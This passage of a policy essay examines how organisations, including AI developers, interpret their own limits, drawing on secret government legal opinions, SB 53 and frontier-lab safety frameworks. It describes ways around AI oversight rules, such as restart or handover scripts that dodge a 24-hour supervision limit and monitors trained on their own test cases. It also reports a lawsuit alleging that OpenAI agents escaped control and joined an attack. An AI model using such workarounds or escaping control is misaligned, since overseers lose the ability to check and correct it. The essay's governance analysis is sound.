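3. The safeguard is working when a monitor checks every command before it takes effect and stops at least 95% of the sabotage attempts in Annex B.
4. The chief executive may sign one exception for each model. It lasts 14 days and cannot be renewed.
5. If any member of the Safety Advisory Group records a stricter reading in writing, OpenAI must follow it until it publishes an amendment.

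The limit of 1,000 hours allows about six copies to run continuously. A lawyer who wanted to launch a model could no longer argue about autonomy, but she could still make other arguments.

| Words | The lawyer's argument | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "rule out" | The testers tried for an afternoon and the model failed | Fix a minimum number of attempts and the tools to use |
| "versions" | A small model trained to imitate the first one is a new model | Count any model trained on the first one's outputs |
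| "hours" | The text limits time, so faster chips can do five times the work | Limit the amount of text the model produces |
| "95%" | The monitor passes, because engineers trained it on Annex B | Keep the test cases from the engineers |
| "each model" | Every update is a new model with its own exception | Allow one exception for all versions together |

The last argument is the most dangerous because a company that updates its model every two weeks could sign 26 two-week exceptions a year, covering 364 days.

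OpenAI would also have to change the heading of this column in its table from "safeguard guidelines" to "requirements", because a lawyer could argue that guidelines do not bind the company, however exact they are. The fifth sentence of the redraft depends on a member of the group being willing to put an unwelcome reading in writing.

### A redraft of the autonomous-weapons clause

In its Pentagon contract, OpenAI agreed to a ban on independently directing autonomous weapons that applies only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". A version that does not depend on other texts might read:

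1. The AI system may not select a target for attack, or steer or fire a weapon at it, unless a person has approved that target.
2. A target is one person, vehicle, vessel, aircraft or building. The person must approve each target separately, after viewing an image of it that is no more than five minutes old.
3. These limits apply whatever law or department policy permits, now or later.
4. The deputy secretary of defence may exempt a named system for intercepting incoming missiles, for 90 days at a time, after notifying the supplier.
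5. Only a written amendment signed by both parties can change these limits.

A Pentagon lawyer looking for a loose reading could start with the word "approved", since an officer who spends two seconds on each of 40 images can approve all 40 targets in 80 seconds. The contract could require ten seconds for each image, but the officer could still approve targets without thinking. The age of the image also matters, because a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels 2.5 kilometres in five minutes.

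The lawyer could also argue that the model only ranks possible targets and that another company's program selects the one at the top. Or the model could write targeting software months before a drone runs it. The supplier would say that the model had selected the targets through the software. The Pentagon would answer that the drone's program selected them, and that the contract does not limit what software the model may write. The parties could extend the ban to software the model writes, but then it might also cover harmless navigation code.

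The fourth sentence names a signatory and an expiry date but does not limit renewals, so a determined department could renew an exemption indefinitely. But such a limit would be hard to justify for a ship's missile defences, which its crew will need for as long as the ship is in service.

The largest obstacle is that the Pentagon would probably refuse to sign the redraft, because the third sentence is the kind of limit it rejected in its dispute with Anthropic. A supplier with less bargaining power might get more from a modest change, such as keeping the original clause but defining "human control" as a person's approval of each target. The clause would still apply only where some other rule required human control, but the parties would at least agree on what the term meant.

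### Precise rules and creative compliance

The main objection to precise rules is that they show people what to design around. Doreen McBarnet, a scholar of law and society, calls following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose "creative compliance". She and Christopher Whelan studied British companies that kept debts out of their accounts. Company law required a group to include its subsidiaries' debts and defined a subsidiary by exact tests, such as ownership of more than half the shares. Companies therefore set up businesses that they controlled in practice but that fell just outside the definition, so their lawyers did not need to stretch the meaning of any word.

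An AI developer could do the same with the 24-hour rule by handing the work and detailed notes to a new agent every 23 hours. If the rule's worked example covers only restarts that keep an agent's memory, each new agent arguably begins a new run.

Precision still helps because designing around a rule usually takes more work than reinterpreting a word, and leaves evidence for investigators. The British companies had to create real businesses and sign real contracts. Precision helps less with software, where an engineer may need only an afternoon to write the handover script.

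Precise rules also go out of date. A limit on computing hours becomes looser as chips improve, and a list of approved tools soon omits the ones engineers use. Congress's 2015 statute on the interrogation manual scheduled the first review no sooner than three years after enactment, which would be far too slow for AI.

Outdated or overbroad rules create pressure to change or ignore them. If a rule stops 100 jobs a month and 99 turn out to be harmless, managers will start signing exceptions without reading them. Amending a rule openly is better than ignoring it, since outsiders can see and criticise the change. A rule that everyone ignores may be worse than no rule, because staff learn that written limits are optional while outsiders are still reassured by it.

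### When a standard does better

Standards work best when someone other than the bound organisation applies them. The European judges could extend "decision" to a credit score because they were free to consider the law's purpose and had no stake in SCHUFA's business. OLC also applied a standard when it asked whether the CIA's techniques would shock the conscience, but it did so in secret for the agency that wanted to use them. A drafter should therefore prefer a rule if internal counsel will probably have the last word, though a standard can catch unforeseen evasions if a court or an independent reviewer will examine the conduct soon.

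Standards also suit conduct that varies too much to list. Nobody could write down every way an AI agent might deceive a customer, and a company that banned 30 particular phrases would still allow other deceptive ones. A general ban on misleading customers is vaguer, but a customer or regulator can apply it to a new form of deception without waiting for an amendment.

A limit can combine a specific rule with a general ban. Congress left the 2005 ban on cruel treatment in force when it extended the interrogation list, so adding a cruel technique to the manual would not make the technique lawful. The 24-hour rule could keep its number and also forbid any arrangement that results in work continuing for more than a day without a person checking it. This would cover the restart script and the handover to a second agent, but would still allow five agents to work in parallel with daily checks. Lawyers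 could still disagree about what counts as checking.

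## Publishing the interpretations

An organisation can publish a limit without publishing how it interprets the limit or what it does under that interpretation. Suppose the developer with the 24-hour rule publishes only the rule. A customer who reads it will think that somebody checks every agent at least once a day. If the developer also publishes its lawyer's conclusion that each restart begins a new run, the customer can see that an agent might work unchecked for much longer. To find out whether any agent has done so, the customer also needs to know how the agents were run, for example that 14 of them used the restart script in August and one ran for 31 days.

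Governments have published a rule and their interpretation of it while hiding the facts they applied it to. From the end of 2004, anyone could read the torture statute and OLC's revised interpretation of it, but the opinions applying that interpretation to waterboarding stayed secret until April 2009.

A public rule with a secret interpretation can mislead people more than no rule would. Legislators who think a statute already forbids something have little reason to forbid it again. Johnsen notes that Congress had already legislated on many of the Bush administration's most disputed policies, which left it with weak or drastic responses such as lengthy investigations, funding cuts and impeachment. Legislators cannot use even these if they don't know about the executive's unusual interpretation. Voters are in a worse position. When Congress extended Section 215, a voter who read the word "relevant"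 could not have known that the government read it to cover her own phone records.

### How long the interpretations stayed secret

| Interpretation | In use from | Public from | When the permission ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Severe pain" in the torture statute | August 2002 | June 2004, after 1 year 10 months | January 2009, 4 years 7 months after disclosure |
| "Relevant" phone records | May 2006 | June 2013, after 7 years 1 month | November 2015, 2 years 5 months after disclosure |
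| OpenAI's misalignment safeguard | February 2026 | The day OpenAI released the model | No change by early December 2026, 10 months after disclosure |

OpenAI's critics could respond almost at once, and within a week The Midas Project accused the company of breaking its framework. Critics of the two government interpretations had to wait for a leak. But publication alone did not end the permission in any of the three cases. The CIA's permission lasted more than four years after the first leak, partly because the opinion that approved specific techniques was still secret.

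Three cases cannot show how much sooner a government would have changed course if it had published its interpretation on the first day. The leaks brought political pressure as well as disclosure. The interrogation opinion reached the press weeks after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison had caused public outrage, and Snowden's documents showed Americans that the NSA was collecting their records. Nothing comparable accompanied OpenAI's note. The comparison also leaves out any secret interpretation that never leaked.

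Another case better isolates the effect of informed criticism. In 2010 OLC secretly approved killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom the government considered a terrorist threat. After news leaked that he was on a CIA kill list, a law professor pointed out in a blog post that a statute prohibits Americans from killing other Americans abroad. The professor had not seen OLC's short memo, which did not discuss that statute, a serious omission. According to POGO, OLC's lawyers saw the post and wrote a second, more detailed memo. The criticism improved OLC's reasoning, but the second memo still approved the killing.

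### The opinion on the 2025 boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, the American military began attacking boats suspected of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. Three days after the first strike, OLC issued a written opinion on the legality of the strikes, according to *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling by the federal judge deciding whether the public may read the OLC opinion. The strikes had killed 234 people by the end of September 2026.

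The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is suing to obtain the opinion and summarises press reports about it in *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. OLC reportedly concluded that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that those who authorise or carry out the strikes are immune from prosecution. If so, the opinion can protect officials even though the public cannot read it.

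In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi refused to tell a Senate committee whether the opinion existed. According to the ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive* (2025), a nominee for Army general counsel acknowledged the opinion at another hearing the same day. In mid-November the administration let members of Congress and their staff read it. One senator called it "broad enough to authorize just about anything". Several members criticised its reasoning and asked the administration to release the opinion, but the strikes continued. Legislators who criticise an opinion they may read but not publish cannot show voters where its argument goes wrong.

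In court, the government and the ACLU disagreed about whether the opinion was advice or law. The U.S. government (2026) argued that legal advice is "only one of many inputs" into a decision to use force. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes". An agency that applies an opinion this way may not keep it as "secret law" by labelling it advice. The privileges for internal deliberation and for lawyers' advice to clients therefore did not protect the opinion.

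But Engelmayer also held that the presidential communications privilege might cover the whole opinion. The government would lose this privilege if it had shared the opinion beyond the President's close advisers for purposes other than informing his decisions. The judge ordered the government to give him a private list of everyone who had seen the opinion, with dates and reasons. The government asked him to withdraw that order, and on October 27 he refused, calling its arguments "baseless".

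Under this privilege, the government can keep an opinion secret by showing that very few people have read it. This gives officials a reason to exclude the colleagues most likely to find mistakes. POGO recounts that investigators found tight restrictions on access had helped serious flaws in both the interrogation and surveillance opinions go unnoticed.

The government filed another declaration and brief on November 10. The ACLU replied on November 20 that these filings confirmed the privilege did not apply (Kalmbacher, 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*). The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the opinion has been secret for 15 months.

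The ACLU may still win. In the al-Awlaki case, a federal appeals court ordered the release of OLC's memo in 2014 because officials had publicly defended the legality of drone strikes, Truthout reported. But the strike that killed al-Awlaki was in 2011. The Freedom of Information Act, the statute behind both lawsuits, applies only to federal agencies, so nobody can use it to demand an AI company's interpretation of its own safety framework.

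### Existing duties to publish

OLC's 2010 guidance tells its lawyers to presume that they should publish significant opinions "fully and promptly". It makes exceptions for classified information, confidential advice and internal deliberation, and these can cover almost any opinion on national security. Before publishing, OLC also consults the agency that requested the opinion. OLC's acting head, David Barron, signed the guidance on July 16, 2010, the same day he signed the longer al-Awlaki memo, which stayed secret for nearly four years. According to POGO, OLC reportedly had ten other opinions on targeted killing in 2021, none of them public, and senators had seen only a handful.

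The rule for surveillance courts is stricter. Since 2015 the USA FREEDOM Act has required the Director of National Intelligence to review every opinion from these courts that contains a significant interpretation of law, and to publish as much of it as practicable. If the whole opinion must stay secret for national security, the government has to publish a summary of the interpretation. The government has released many opinions under this system, some of them slowly. In October 2018 a judge found that the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted communications were unlawful, and the public learned of the ruling a year later. The Act originally set no deadline, but in 2024 Congress required officials to finish each review within 180 days of starting it. The duty covers only court opinions, so an agency can still keep its own interpretation secret if it never takes the question to the court.

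AI companies mainly have to publish rules and facts. A large developer that redacts the documents it publishes under California's SB 53 must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the originals for five years. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The state will publish summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints, but the first summaries are not due until 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well these channels work.

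The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives regulators more of a company's reasoning. Before releasing a model covered by the code's safety chapter, a company that has signed the code must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would change that judgement. When it updates its framework, it must record what changed and why. The company also promises to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and not to retaliate against staff who take concerns to the authorities. The public receives only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

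Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a company to publish a new interpretation before acting on it. Under either, a whistleblower might reveal a doubtful interpretation, but only after noticing it and deciding to take the risk.

### Objections to publishing

Lawyers who expect the public to read their advice may leave out doubts or give their real opinion by telephone. This risk is a good reason to keep drafts and early discussions private, but a weaker reason to withhold an answer once the organisation has adopted it and staff begin to act on it. Engelmayer's ruling drew a similar distinction between advice and working law. Lawyers would also have less reason to move their advice to the telephone if staff could rely only on a published answer.

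Some opinions contain facts that a government has good reason to hide. The Justice Department argued at a hearing in June 2026 that releasing the boat-strike opinion could compromise intelligence sources, Common Dreams reported. But a government can often separate such facts from the legal reasoning. For example, the Pentagon could announce that choosing an area does not count as "selecting" the targets in it, without revealing the range or sensors of any weapon.

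It is harder to publish a legal interpretation and keep the programme secret when the interpretation itself reveals the programme. If the government had announced in 2006 that every phone record was "relevant", terrorists would have learned what the NSA was collecting. But the government could still have said that "relevant" may include large collections in which most of the records concern people under no suspicion. That would have warned legislators and voters about the legal claim without identifying the type of record.

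Companies also have reason to stay silent because admitting doubt can help an opponent in court. The Midas Project used OpenAI's disclosures against it, and a company that had quietly adopted the same interpretation would probably have attracted less attention. Legislators could reduce this disadvantage by lowering the penalty for a wrong interpretation if the company published it in advance and raising the penalty if the company concealed it. Publication should not excuse the breach altogether, since a company could then permit itself anything by announcing it.

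A published interpretation can also gain authority that it doesn't deserve. Other companies may copy it, and a regulator who doesn't object at first may find it harder to object later. But secret interpretations can be copied too. A Pentagon working group adopted OLC's secret interrogation arguments. Critics can at least answer an interpretation that is published. The organisation could publish objections beside it and give it an expiry date so that it doesn't become a permanent precedent.

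### When the facts stay hidden

Even a public conclusion by an independent reviewer can be hard to check. For example, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping competitors.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times. Readers cannot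 use the hidden evidence to judge which end of that range is more likely.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates how a public summary can sound more certain than the private analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a consistent central estimate, just below two, but added a caveat that the public version left out: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

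That doubt matters when a company is close to a threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report gave readers less reason to suspect this.

Earlier reviews suggest that outside assessments do not always require such extensive redactions. METR (2025) found the redactions in another Anthropic risk report justified on balance. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from redactions noted in the text. In a May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) could publicly explain that it found a staff survey unconvincing because of the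 sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, so readers could judge the criticism for themselves. The evidence about research speed in November may have been more valuable to competitors, so the comparison does not show that Anthropic redacted too much.

### A public register of interpretations

An organisation could keep a public register of how it interprets its limits, and let staff rely only on interpretations in the register. The developer's entry for the restart script might look like this:

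| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 14, posted March 3 |
| Text of the limit | "No agent may run unsupervised for more than 24 hours", version of January 10 |
| Question | Does a restart that keeps the agent's memory begin a new run? |
| Answer | Yes |
| Best argument against | The rule is meant to ensure a daily check, and nobody checks the work at a restart |
| Facts assumed | One agent, working for five days, with no access to customer accounts |
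| Signed by | The general counsel and the head of the project, by name |
| In force | March 10 to June 10 |

The head of the project might read this entry and decide to have an engineer check the agent every day instead. If she signs it, customers and regulators have a week to object before the script runs.

The register needs a few rules to stop lawyers from working around it:

1. An entry is necessary whenever an answer permits something that a reasonable stricter reading would forbid. Routine questions do not need one.
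2. Until an entry is in force, staff must follow the stricter reading and cannot cite a lawyer's private advice as permission.
3. The organisation publishes objections beside the entry, along with its replies.
4. Every three months it reports how often staff relied on each entry and whether the assumed facts were still true.
5. In an emergency, an entry can take effect at once, but it lapses after seven days and the organisation cannot renew it.

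Facts that must stay secret can go in a sealed annex. The public entry would describe the kind of information in the annex and include its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the annex, which would no longer match if anyone altered the file. An outside reviewer would read the annex and have the same right METR had to disclose whether the conclusion depends on hidden facts. The hash proves only that the annex has not changed, so the reviewer would still have to check whether it was true when written.

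The main weakness is the first rule, because the organisation's own lawyer decides whether a stricter reading is reasonable. She could leave out the restart script by claiming that it is obviously legal. The quarterly report would not reveal this, since it covers only existing entries. A regulator could catch some omissions by comparing the register with records of how long agents ran. Employees could catch others, since they would know that an unusual permission is invalid without an entry.

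California could introduce a version of this by extending SB 53's rule on material changes to a framework. Developers would also have to publish and justify any material change in how they interpret the framework before relying on the new interpretation.

OpenAI's February note resembled a register entry. But the disputed safeguard concerned use of the model inside OpenAI, which had presumably begun before the release. A register would have required OpenAI to post its interpretation before that internal use became large-scale. If OpenAI then had to wait seven days, an objection as quick as The Midas Project's would have arrived before the company could rely on the interpretation.

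## Who reviews the interpretation, and what follows if it is wrong

Publishing an interpretation lets critics object to it, but an objection does not stop anyone from relying on it. To prevent this, someone must be able to reject the interpretation, preferably before the organisation acts. A reviewer's usefulness depends on how independent they are of the operation, whether they have access to the facts, whether they can stop the act, and when they review it.

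| Reviewer | Independence | Access to facts | Power to stop the act | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second internal lawyer | Low | Good, if colleagues share the file | Can refuse to sign, but a superior can overrule | Before |
| Inspector general | Moderate | Wide, within the agency | None | After |
| Board committee | Moderate | Mostly what managers provide | Can be complete | Before |
| Outside evaluator | Moderate to high | What the company allows | None | Before or after |
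| Appointed opposing advocate | High | What the judge and agency provide | None, but the judge has it | Before |
| Regulator | High | Can demand documents | Often needs a court order | After |
| Court | High | What the parties produce | Complete | Often years after |

Reviewers who see a plan early usually work for the organisation or depend on its cooperation. The most independent ones tend to arrive late.

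### Lawyers whom a superior can overrule or replace

A second internal lawyer can stop an operation if senior colleagues support the refusal, as happened at the Justice Department in 2004. But a President can get around such a refusal, as the President did over Libya in 2011.

That June, Charlie Savage reported in the New York Times that the White House had asked OLC's acting head, Caroline Krass, for her office's view informally, alongside the views of other lawyers, instead of requesting OLC's usual binding opinion. President Obama then preferred the White House Counsel's and State Department's reading of "hostilities" to that of Krass and the Pentagon's general counsel, Jeh Johnson. Because OLC had issued no formal opinion, he did not have to overrule one.

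Obama had the legal authority to do this, and his administration defended its theory publicly. But asking several lawyers makes a permissive answer easier to find. If four lawyers each have an independent 30% chance of approving a plan, there is a 76% chance that at least one will.

On June 24 the House of Representatives voted 295–123 against authorising the operation, but then voted 238–180 against restricting its funding, so Congress did not settle the matter. Ten members sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October because they lacked standing. NATO ended the campaign on October 31, more than five months after the 60-day deadline.

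A superior can also replace the lawyer. Since 2004, federal law has barred Defense Department officials from interfering with the independent legal advice of the services' top judge advocates. The law does not guarantee their jobs, however, so Hegseth could still dismiss those officers in February 2025. The effect on their successors is hard to measure, since nobody can count the objections lawyers decide not to raise. Some military lawyers continued to object. That November, NBC News reported that the senior judge advocate at the command overseeing the boat strikes had questioned their legality, and that more senior officials had overruled him.

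### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates an agency from within and can open a case without a request from officials. Much of what the public knows about the interrogation and surveillance programmes comes from these investigations. But the CIA's inspector general did not report until May 2004, more than a year after the agency last used waterboarding, and could only recommend changes.

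Inspectors general also depend on the President for their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. In September a federal judge found that he had broken a law requiring him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. She did not reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again.

### An advocate for the other side

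Until 2015, the surveillance court usually heard only from the government. The USA FREEDOM Act then required it to appoint an outside lawyer when an application raises "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judges find this inappropriate.

According to the federal courts' administrative office, the judges appointed an advocate four times between June and December 2015. The government made more than 1,400 surveillance applications in all of 2015, but most were routine and raised no new legal question. In 2017 the judges appointed nobody. They considered it in three matters, but the government either dropped the application or changed it so that it no longer raised a new legal question. The possibility of an appointment may therefore restrain the government even when no advocate appears, but the government can also use such changes to avoid an unwelcome ruling.

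Advocates have had mixed results. In 2015 one of them, Amy Jeffress, argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were unlawful, but the judge disagreed. In 2018, after the government had disclosed many improper searches, outside lawyers made related arguments and another judge found the FBI's procedures unlawful. The disclosures probably mattered as much as the lawyers' arguments.

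A company could use the same method cheaply by assigning a lawyer to argue, before the restart script is approved, that the script breaks the 24-hour rule. This lawyer would probably become biased towards that side, as Spamann's students did, but that would help balance the bias of the lawyer who wants approval. The company would still need somebody without a stake in the project to judge between them.

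### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's safeguards, then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. The group should also make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so it has to consider the convenience of the operation it reviews.

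The company's leadership can overrule the group, and the board can overrule the leadership. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive material. This gives more people a chance to notice when leaders overrule the group, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

The board's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest reviewer in this chain. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions meant to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety after its restructuring. Under the new arrangements, the committee can halt the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit parent's board but not on the company's. The power to halt a release is less useful against dangers that arise during testing, as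 the July 2026 incident did.

Formal power may also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. That dispute was not about interpreting a safety rule, but a committee that wanted to block a major launch would have to consider that it might face a similar reaction.

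### What outside evaluators can see and compel

An outside evaluator such as METR sees only what its agreement with the company allows. It cannot demand a document, question an unwilling employee or delay a launch. If the agreement permits, it can refuse to endorse a conclusion or say publicly that its access was too limited. METR used that freedom when it criticised Anthropic's account of its research speed. But a company that dislikes such criticism can offer less access next time.

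Under OpenAI's framework, the company decides whether to invite outside testers. The Safety Advisory Group may also seek an independent expert's opinion, but does not have to.

Evaluators can still give legislators new facts. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that nonprofits such as METR have testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions in prompts to restrain them. A legislator who knows this can ask whether a framework's promise of "oversight" means that a person monitors the model.

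### The inquiry into the interrogation lawyers

The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, began examining the interrogation opinions in 2004. Investigators could not recover most of Yoo's emails. In their final report, dated July 29, 2009, they concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct by failing in his duty to give independent and candid advice, and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded the same duty. They recommended referring both men to state bar authorities, which can suspend or disbar a lawyer.

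On January 5, 2010, David Margolis, a senior career official, rejected the recommendation. He agreed that the opinions had serious flaws and found that both men had shown poor judgement. But the department's test for misconduct required a breach of a known and unambiguous obligation, and he thought the investigators had not identified one. He added that he was not endorsing the opinions.

Margolis had a fair point about notice, since discipline can end a career and lawyers should be able to know the standard in advance. But his decision came more than seven years after the opinions and a year after the government stopped relying on them. A lawyer asked for a similar opinion today would have little reason to expect discipline, although both men's reputations suffered.

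A civil suit by José Padilla, an American whom the military had held as an enemy combatant, also failed. Padilla sued Yoo for damages, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2012 because officials are immune unless they violate clearly established law. The judges held that in 2001–2003 it was debatable whether the treatment Padilla described amounted to torture. Yoo had used the uncertain meaning of "torture" to justify the interrogations, and that uncertainty later helped protect him from the suit.

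Margulies opposes such suits and disbarment, but recognises that having no sanctions creates a "climate of impunity". One of his examples is *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that senior officials are not liable merely for failing to supervise subordinates who abused immigration detainees. If neither the adviser nor the supervisor faces consequences for a mistake, the organisation has to rely on the people who carry out the order to question it.

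### Relying on a lawyer's advice

Those people often have legal protection too. In ordinary criminal cases, defendants can argue that they relied on a lawyer's advice and so did not intend to break the law. This generally works only if they gave the lawyer all the important facts, asked before acting and followed the advice in good faith. It does not help with offences that require no such intent. Government advice can protect people even when private advice would not, because courts are reluctant to convict someone who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that the conduct was lawful.

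Congress strengthened this protection for interrogators. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 gave them a defence if they did not know that an officially authorised practice was unlawful and a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known either. The Act called good-faith reliance on counsel "an important factor" in deciding whether such a person would have known. A 2006 law extended the defence back to September 11, 2001.

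In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder promised not to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within OLC's advice. Interrogators who had gone beyond the advice could still be prosecuted, and a prosecutor, John Durham, reviewed the treatment of 101 detainees. He opened full criminal investigations into two deaths and closed both in 2012 without charges. The factual conditions in OLC's advice could in principle have limited the protection it gave, but they led to no convictions.

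Company managers have a weaker defence under SB 53, because its penalty provision, California Business and Professions Code section 22757.15, does not mention intent. A sincere legal opinion might persuade a court that the violation was less severe, which would lower the penalty, but the company would still be in breach. The company would normally have to disclose the opinion to use it this way. If engineers had told the lawyer that one agent would run for five days and it ran for 31, the disclosure would also reveal that discrepancy.

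### Getting a case into court

People who suspect secret conduct often cannot prove that it affected them, and those who can may still get no remedy. In 2004 the government accidentally gave lawyers for Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, a classified document about surveillance of the charity, but an appeals court ruled that the state secrets privilege barred its use. The plaintiffs started again with public evidence, and in 2010 a judge found that the government had unlawfully intercepted their calls and awarded two of the charity's lawyers $20,400 each. In 2012, after six years of litigation, the appeals court overturned the award because Congress had not allowed damages suits against the government under the part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that the plaintiffs had relied on.

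Private parties cannot sue over noncompliance with SB 53, as the National Law Review notes. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes an exception for whistleblowers, who can sue when a company violates their own rights and can recover their legal fees. A customer harmed by a bad interpretation would have to sue under another law.

In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. California's Unfair Competition Law allows private suits only by those who have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to an unlawful practice, so the nonprofits plausibly have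 standing to sue. It is less certain that private plaintiffs can use the law to enforce a company's safety framework, because the legislature reserved SB 53's penalties for the Attorney General.

### What California has done so far

In February 2026, Nolan noted that the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex could lead to the first test of SB 53. The group's founder called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies. As of early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta appears to have taken no public action on the complaint.

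According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, California Attorney General Bonta's office opened an investigation into the July attack in September and then served a subpoena for more details. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, that OpenAI missed signs of their escape in the preceding weeks, and that it broke its own internal policies. The company had reportedly admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

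The complaint also describes how hard it can be for a regulator to get facts. It accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. No court has yet decided which account is right.

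The first page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which could make OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework less important. A nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public, whatever a company's lawyers think "long-range autonomy" means. A claim of misleading the public depends on what ordinary people would understand, so a special definition would be a poor defence. But both laws are broad standards, so a developer cannot easily tell in advance what they require of an experiment.

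SB 53's penalty may be too small to change a large developer's decisions. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum of $1 million per violation equals about 18 hours of revenue. Suppose a new model would bring in $2 million a day and a strict reading of the law would delay it by ten days. A permissive reading would then bring in an extra $20 million, and the company would keep $19 million of it even after paying the maximum for one violation. A court might count several violations, though, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine.

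The European Union's AI Act sets larger penalties. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

### Whether review only lends legitimacy

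Sceptics argue that review mainly makes an organisation's plans look respectable. Officials who have already decided to act can say that lawyers approved, which may quiet colleagues who would otherwise object. Margulies writes that the lawyers behind the interrogation and surveillance opinions legitimised the policies they advised on.

High approval rates are only weak evidence for this view. The surveillance court rejected none of the government's applications for electronic surveillance in 2015, but it modified 80 of them, about one in 18, and officials may have dropped or rewritten weak applications before filing them. A better test is whether review changes what an organisation does. The Justice Department's refusal in 2004 delayed and limited the NSA's collection of internet metadata but did not end it.

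The interrogation programme suggests that a compliant reviewer can be worse than none, because people do things with its approval that they would not have risked on their own. The CIA waited for OLC's approval before using waterboarding, so its officers might not have gone ahead without it. If so, OLC had the power to prevent the conduct and used its authority to permit it.

Delay gives even a weak reviewer some influence. In the example of the new model, a ten-day review costs the developer $20 million in revenue, so its managers have a reason to design the product to avoid a dispute. But they have the same reason to choose a faster and friendlier reviewer. Review also delays harmless products, unless the reviewer can clear easy cases quickly.

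### Reviewers whom nobody asks

A stricter reviewer gives an organisation more reason not to consult it. Bruce Ackerman has proposed transferring OLC's role to a "Supreme Executive Tribunal" that would decide legal questions more like a court. Margulies replies that a President could leave such a body unused, "like a stately mansion which no one can afford to maintain", and turn to more pliable lawyers. The concern is realistic, because the White House reduced OLC's influence in the Libya episode without abolishing the office.

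This is a reason to make review hard to avoid, but not necessarily to make it lenient. A reviewer who always agrees in order to stay involved gives the organisation little more than its own lawyers could. Inspectors general can start their own investigations, and a statute can require a review before an act is lawful. Protection for relying on legal advice could also depend on consulting the right reviewer, so that an official who obtained a convenient opinion elsewhere would act at personal risk.

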